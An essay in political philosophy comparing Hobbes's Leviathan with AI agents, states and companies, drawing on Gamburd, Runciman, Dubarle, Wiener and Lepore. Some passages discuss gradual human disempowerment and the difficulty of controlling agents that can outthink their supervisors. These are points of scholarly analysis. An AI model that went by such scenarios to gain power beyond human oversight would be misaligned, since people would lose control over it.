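In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, produced by software agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time, with the velocity becoming infinite. According to the mathematician Alexander Gamburd, in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, some ten thousand agents worked on it together for eighty-eight hours. OpenAI released a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When Gamburd wrote, nobody had said publicly that they had read the whole text. He sees the title page of *Leviathan* redrawn in this proof.

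Dyson's word "distributed" suits these agents better than it suits the commonwealth. They divided a calculation among themselves and produced a result together, and Hobbes never says that subjects do this. But Gamburd goes beyond the text when he writes that chapter 5 defines reason, "artificial and natural alike", as reckoning. Hobbes is defining a faculty of the human mind there and does not mention artificial reason.

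Both are composites, but Hobbes's sovereign gets his authority from his subjects, while OpenAI's agents got whatever permission they had from the company that set them to work.

The head is also harder to identify. The giant in the engraving has the head of one crowned man. OpenAI has its name on the proof, but its researchers did not direct the work as a sovereign would. One of them, Dan Roberts, compared their role to that of a bumble bee, carrying bits of information between groups of agents. The Lean checker determines only whether each step is valid. Gamburd argues that the sovereign is outside the composite. He gives that role to the mathematical community, because it decides whether a proof that nobody can follow will count as mathematics.

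Gamburd also warns of what would follow if mathematicians accepted such a proof. Carl Schmitt took Hobbes's view to be that a miracle is whatever the sovereign commands his subjects to believe is one. Gamburd replaces "miracle" with "theorem" and "sovereign" with "certifier", and ties the result to the maxim that authority, not truth, makes law. Hobbes would accept the maxim, since he says in chapter 26 that the opinions of writers do not become law however true they are, but he would not extend it to theorems. A proof is more like a sum than a law, and nobody can make a sum correct by approving it. Gamburd could have found better support in chapter 5, where Hobbes describes the master of a household who adds up his bills without asking how each was calculated. Someone who takes conclusions on trust like this "does not know any thing; but onely beleeveth". A mathematician who accepts the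 theorem only because the checker accepted it is in the same position, even though the checker is far more reliable than a tradesman's arithmetic.

At the end of the essay, Gamburd contrasts what the two Leviathans are made of. Hobbes's was made of men, who could withdraw their consent, and the new one is made of men's writings, which cannot. The small figures, which stood for agents earlier in the essay, now stand for the texts those agents learned from. The contrast also makes Hobbes seem more permissive than he was. In his theory, subjects have no right to withdraw their authorisation at will, although they may defend themselves against anyone who comes to kill them, even on the sovereign's orders. They can still disobey in practice, and if enough of them do, the artificial man dies. An AI agent can also refuse an instruction, but OpenAI can start another copy in its place.

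## Runciman and others: states, companies and AI as artificial agents

Runciman rejects Dyson's idea of a thinking state, but in *The Handover* he still groups states, companies and AI systems together as artificial agents, meaning human-made things that act in the world. Such agents do not need to think. His example is a thermostat, which turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why.

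Groups can also separate thinking from acting. Runciman describes a management training exercise in which a team must cross an imaginary river on a conference-room carpet, using pieces of paper as islands. The gaps are too wide for anyone to cross alone, so the team has to agree on a plan and form a kind of bridge out of its members. In this exercise, the same people plan and lift. For the 2022 World Cup stadiums in Qatar, architects planned together, while migrant workers did the physical work and had no say in the plan.

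### Robot, algorithm, thinking machine, agent

Runciman tries four descriptions of Hobbes's state, beginning with the robot. He says "automaton" was Hobbes's own term for the state, as he did in *How Democracy Ends* (2018), which is excerpted in The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*. But Hobbes used the word only for engines such as watches. Runciman drops the robot because people can see and touch one, whereas nobody has ever touched Leviathan. He keeps the idea that the state has a mechanism that makes it reliable whoever is in charge.

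Runciman next compares the state to an algorithm, a set of steps for getting a result. Just as a cook produces food by following a recipe, the state's procedures are supposed to produce safer, healthier and happier people. He moves on without refuting the comparison. It fits the parts of government that are procedures, such as counting votes or assessing tax. But a recipe needs a cook, and a state also includes the officials who carry out its procedures, sometimes badly.

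Runciman rejects Dyson's view of the state as a thinking machine and treats it as an agent. The state's decisions are of ordinary human quality, but they have consequences that no private person could bring about. He calls this power "superagency". For example, a finance minister who complains about a tax over dinner changes nothing, but if she uses her office to abolish it, millions of people pay less, even though her reasoning may be the same.

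Runciman says that Hobbes called the state an "artificial person" because it can act in its own right. That is doubtful, since *Skinner's Hobbes and the Person of the State* (Oxford Faculty of History) observes that Hobbes does not say explicitly what type of person the state is. Runciman's account of masks is closer to Hobbes's theory of representation. An actor and a mask together make a character that neither could make alone, just as a minister's signature needs both the minister and the office.

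The four descriptions can also apply to a company and an AI agent, such as the one that orders paper for a printing firm in the earlier example.

| Description | A state | A company | The paper-buying AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: a machine with a body | No. It has soldiers and buildings but no single body | No, for the same reason | No. It is software, though it runs on physical machines |
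| Algorithm: steps that lead to a result | In part. Officials follow procedures but also interpret them | In part | More nearly, since it is a program, but nobody wrote out its every choice |
| Thinking machine | No, according to Runciman | Its staff think; whether the company does is disputed | Yes, if thinking means reckoning: it compares prices and plans an order |
| Agent | Yes, on a huge scale | Yes, within the law | Yes, up to £5,000 at a time |

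The state and the AI agent are almost opposites in this table, which is hidden by accurately calling both of them agents. The state has enormous power to act but reasons no better than the people who run it. The AI agent may compare a thousand prices before a manager has read one, but it can do very little with the result. It would gain superagency if a state or a large company let it use their powers, which is why Runciman cares so much about how states, companies and AI will deal with each other.

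### Copying states, and the First Singularity

Runciman compares modern states and companies to machines, but not every powerful organisation. He denies that the Roman Empire was a robot, although it lasted longer than any state that exists today. The most important difference, for him, is that people can copy modern states and companies from one place to another. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except prosperity, so he infers that both have used the same blueprint, which works "regardless of the people and places". Hobbes gives this view some support in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, where he says that making and maintaining commonwealths depends on rules, like arithmetic, rather than on practice, like tennis.

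However, two rich countries are weak evidence for a blueprint, because many poor countries also have ministries, courts and company law. In *The Handover by David Runciman*, a hostile review for Open Letters Review, Steve Donoghue quotes this passage and calls it "startlingly stupid". That is unfair to Runciman, who admits that copying a state is harder than it looks. But he also grants that no two states or companies are identical. A firm can run a thousand identical copies of an AI agent, so software can be copied much more exactly than the institutions he compares it with.

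Runciman believes that the spread of states and companies helped to change human life. Over the past two centuries, economies grew rapidly after millennia of near stagnation, life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure reached people outside the elite. Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean a coming moment when advances in machines change what it is to be human. Runciman calls the earlier change "the First Singularity", so an AI transformation would be the second.

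The name implies more than his argument establishes. He dates the modern state to the seventeenth century, well before the growth began, and he lists other explanations for it, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck. He claims only that states and companies "facilitated" the change, which is hard to deny but doesn't settle how much of it they caused. His further point that they made AI possible is easier to accept, since they had the money and power to build it.

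Runciman expects states and companies to compete for control of AI, and he asks whether AI will strengthen or hinder them. He also considers that all three might cooperate and leave people out. The 2018 excerpt in The Economist contains an earlier version of this worry, about companies alone. The East India Company fought wars and raised taxes before the British state nationalised it in 1858, and Runciman concludes from such cases that only a strong state can control companies. He exaggerates when he adds that corporations were the machines that most frightened Hobbes. Hobbes complains about them in chapter 29, but as one of many things that weaken a state, and he was far more afraid of civil war.

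### Institutions made of people

Donoghue's main objection is that states and companies consist of human beings and cannot exist apart from them, whereas AI increasingly operates on its own. Paschal Donohoe, an Irish government minister when he reviewed the book, also thinks its treatment of this point is underdeveloped. He writes in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover* that states and corporations "do not exist independently of voters or shareholders".

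Runciman anticipates the claim that a state is nothing more than its members. He accepts that states and companies have never fully escaped their human make-up, but argues that they have powers nobody can explain by adding up their members' thoughts and actions. He also warns that people who treat a state as merely "us" risk failing to hold it responsible for its choices. This is a good answer, because a state can outlive all its present members and so does not depend on any particular person.

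A state still depends on people, and they can refuse. A general can replace one soldier who will not fire on a crowd, but not the whole army. Officials can also delay, leak or resign, so an order that needs ten thousand willing people gives each of them a chance to obstruct it. An operator who gives the same order to AI agents avoids this problem if they are copies of one system that complies. If that system refuses, all the copies may refuse, but the decision then rests with whoever trained it. Donoghue's objection therefore identifies a real difference, but it does not defeat the comparison, because states and companies can replace their human parts with AI.

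*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on human work and cooperation. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems did most of the work, produced the revenue and enforced the orders, that reason would weaken, and elections might not make up for it. People could lose power this way without any AI system seizing it. The argument applies to Hobbes's artificial man, though it does not rely on Hobbes. He compared reward and punishment to the nerves that move the artificial man's members, and they work only on members who can hope and fear.

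Donoghue also denies that any state or company came into being as a tool. He is probably right about many states, which began in conquest, but the claim is too strong for companies, since people have set up many of them to dig one canal or run one railway. Donohoe makes a more useful point, which Hobbes would have accepted, that corporations depend on a legal framework that states create.

### Whether companies are already AIs

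In his first chapter, Runciman says that Hobbes's Leviathan is not an artificial intelligence. Some readers nonetheless take him to mean that states and companies are themselves AIs. Smith's favourable review, *Cyborgs Old & New*, credits him with the view that two "artificial intelligences", the state and the corporation, have defined modern life, and adds that Hobbes explicitly thought of the state this way. Runciman does allow elsewhere that groups could be intelligent. *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) quotes his suggestion, which follows the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, that a well-run democracy might achieve "genuine collective artificial intelligence", something Leviathan never could.

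The claim that companies are AIs can make advanced AI seem familiar. If companies are already superintelligent, people have lived with superintelligence for centuries and know roughly how to regulate it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015). He wrote that no number of chimpanzees could form a team clever enough to learn to write, and no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could form one that beats a chess grandmaster. Adding members gives a group more labor and knowledge, but some problems need a better thinker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argues in *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that companies do not fully have the abilities that would set a superintelligence apart.

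Groups can solve some problems that no member could solve alone. A company can design an airliner, for example, by dividing the job into pieces that individual engineers can understand. But this method doesn't work for a problem that nobody knows how to divide.

Runciman can accept nearly all of this, because superagency doesn't require superior intelligence. A thousand eight-year-olds would lose to the grandmaster at chess, but together they could move furniture that he could not move alone. Runciman's emphasis on action therefore protects the comparison from Alexander's objection, but it also limits the comparison's use. The history of states and companies is evidence about how to control agents that are more powerful than any person but only about as intelligent. It is much weaker evidence about how to control agents that can outthink their supervisors, which is the case that concerns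 Alexander and Yudkowsky.

### Dubarle's machine to govern

The comparison between Leviathan and computers is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published Dominique Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle was a Dominican friar with an interest in logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that hardly any machines we would call computers existed at the time, and none in France.

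Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect information on production, markets and opinion, combine this with the average psychology of the population, and work out how events would probably develop. It would then choose the best available policy, much as a chess machine chooses a move. The state would become the best-informed player in every game and the only coordinator of them all. Without needing violence, the state could force anyone who played against it to choose between ruin and cooperation.

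Dubarle saw a serious difficulty in the fact that people change the rules of human affairs while they are playing, partly in response to the results. Opinion polls had also just failed to predict the American presidential election. He thought the game could be stable only if skilled players exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if everyone had enough goodwill to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged players. He concluded that the century could bring either endless turbulence or "a prodigious Leviathan", next to which Hobbes's was "nothing but a pleasant joke". The French text, reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021) by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of critics of technology, has "political Leviathan" instead of "prodigious Leviathan".

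Dubarle names Hobbes there but does not discuss him. Hobbes's sovereign keeps order by threatening punishment and does not need to predict the market. Dubarle's machine wins by having more information than everyone else, so it is closer to Dyson's thinking state than to Runciman's agent. Dubarle's condition about goodwill is more like Hobbes, who also has everyone hand over judgement to one man or assembly for the sake of stability, though mainly out of fear.

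Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quotes the article at length, including the line about Hobbes, but does not discuss Hobbes in his reply. He thought the machine far too crude to gain control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or would govern by methods as narrow as a machine's. He believed this was already happening in the Cold War, with the American and Soviet versions of the *machine à gouverner* each a "mechanistic technique" in the hands of "a machine-like group of men". His account of the danger does not depend on machines being as crude as he judged them to be in the 1950s.

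Dubarle soon lowered his expectations. Triclot reports that by September 1950 Dubarle was writing that the means for a scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Triclot also describes how the French engineer Louis Couffignal was then designing a calculating machine modelled on an office of human calculators, with the work divided among its parts. Hobbes had made the opposite comparison, using a machine to describe an organisation. Couffignal's project failed and ended in 1952.

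### The state as an AI, and rule by AI

Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation*, a chapter from a collection on China and AI, reads Hobbes more literally. It calls his account of the state "the very literal construction of an artificial intelligence". It argues that, for Hobbes, human art imitates an animal by making a watch, and then imitates man by making the state. Since reason is what distinguishes man, the state must reason too. On this reading, the state has a will distinct from its sovereign's and calculates the means to its ends.

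Hobbes does move from animal to man, and the Urbanomic chapter is right that he gives the state a reason and a will. But it misidentifies them. In Hobbes's list, the state's reason and will are equity and laws, and its nerves are reward and punishment. The chapter treats law as the nerves instead, and so can interpret the state's reason as a faculty of calculation. Hobbes never describes the commonwealth doing calculations of its own, and in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* its will is the sovereign's. The chapter's reading is therefore not "literal", because it adds an intelligence that Hobbes does not describe.

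The historian Jill Lepore uses the phrase "the Artificial State", which resembles Hobbes's "artificial man", for something he did not describe. Her *New Yorker* essay *The Artificial State* (Lepore, 2024) discusses how algorithms shaped American civic life as trust in government fell. Her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* defines the term as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai, 2026, *Rule by automation*). Lepore contrasts monarchies, which rest on religion and mystery, and republics, which rest on facts, with the Artificial State, which rests on data and prediction. She thinks it brings mystery back, because machines supposedly know what people cannot.

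According to a Chinese review, 俞 (2026), Lepore takes up Hobbes's "artificial man" in *人造国家* ("The Artificial State") and calls its modern form a new Leviathan. She describes this as both a metaphorical automaton and an actual robot, an unfinished infrastructure in which networked computers gradually replace the gears of politics. Her main inspiration, however, is the political theorist Hannah Arendt, according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*. Arendt thought that totalitarianism and automation both make human beings superfluous.

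For Hobbes every state is artificial, including the liberal democracy that Lepore defends, because people made it. Lepore's complaint is about who makes the machinery of government and whether the governed agree to it. She doesn't object to artifice itself, and Kavenna notes in *The Ghost in the Machine* that Lepore's examples of admirable artificial things include pianos and suspension bridges. Hobbes would recognise the question of consent, since his sovereign rules because the subjects have authorised him, and nobody has authorised the makers of an algorithm in that way. But he counts a promise made out of fear, even to a conqueror, as binding, whereas Lepore thinks consent requires voting and open argument. Szalai finds Lepore's picture of democratic life close to sentimental, and doubts that the technology billionaires Lepore accuses of misreading science fiction would behave better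 if they read it well.

Other writers on AI use "Leviathan" to mean an enforcer that ends conflict. This use is common in work on multi-agent learning, where several AI systems learn by interacting and may do badly because none can trust the others. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues put agents based on language models into a simulated struggle for survival. The agents fought at first, then authorised one of themselves as sovereign and lived more peacefully. The experiment draws on Hobbes's account of why people need a ruler, not on his comparison of the state to a man or a watch. An enforcer of this kind could be a single program rather than a body made up of citizens.
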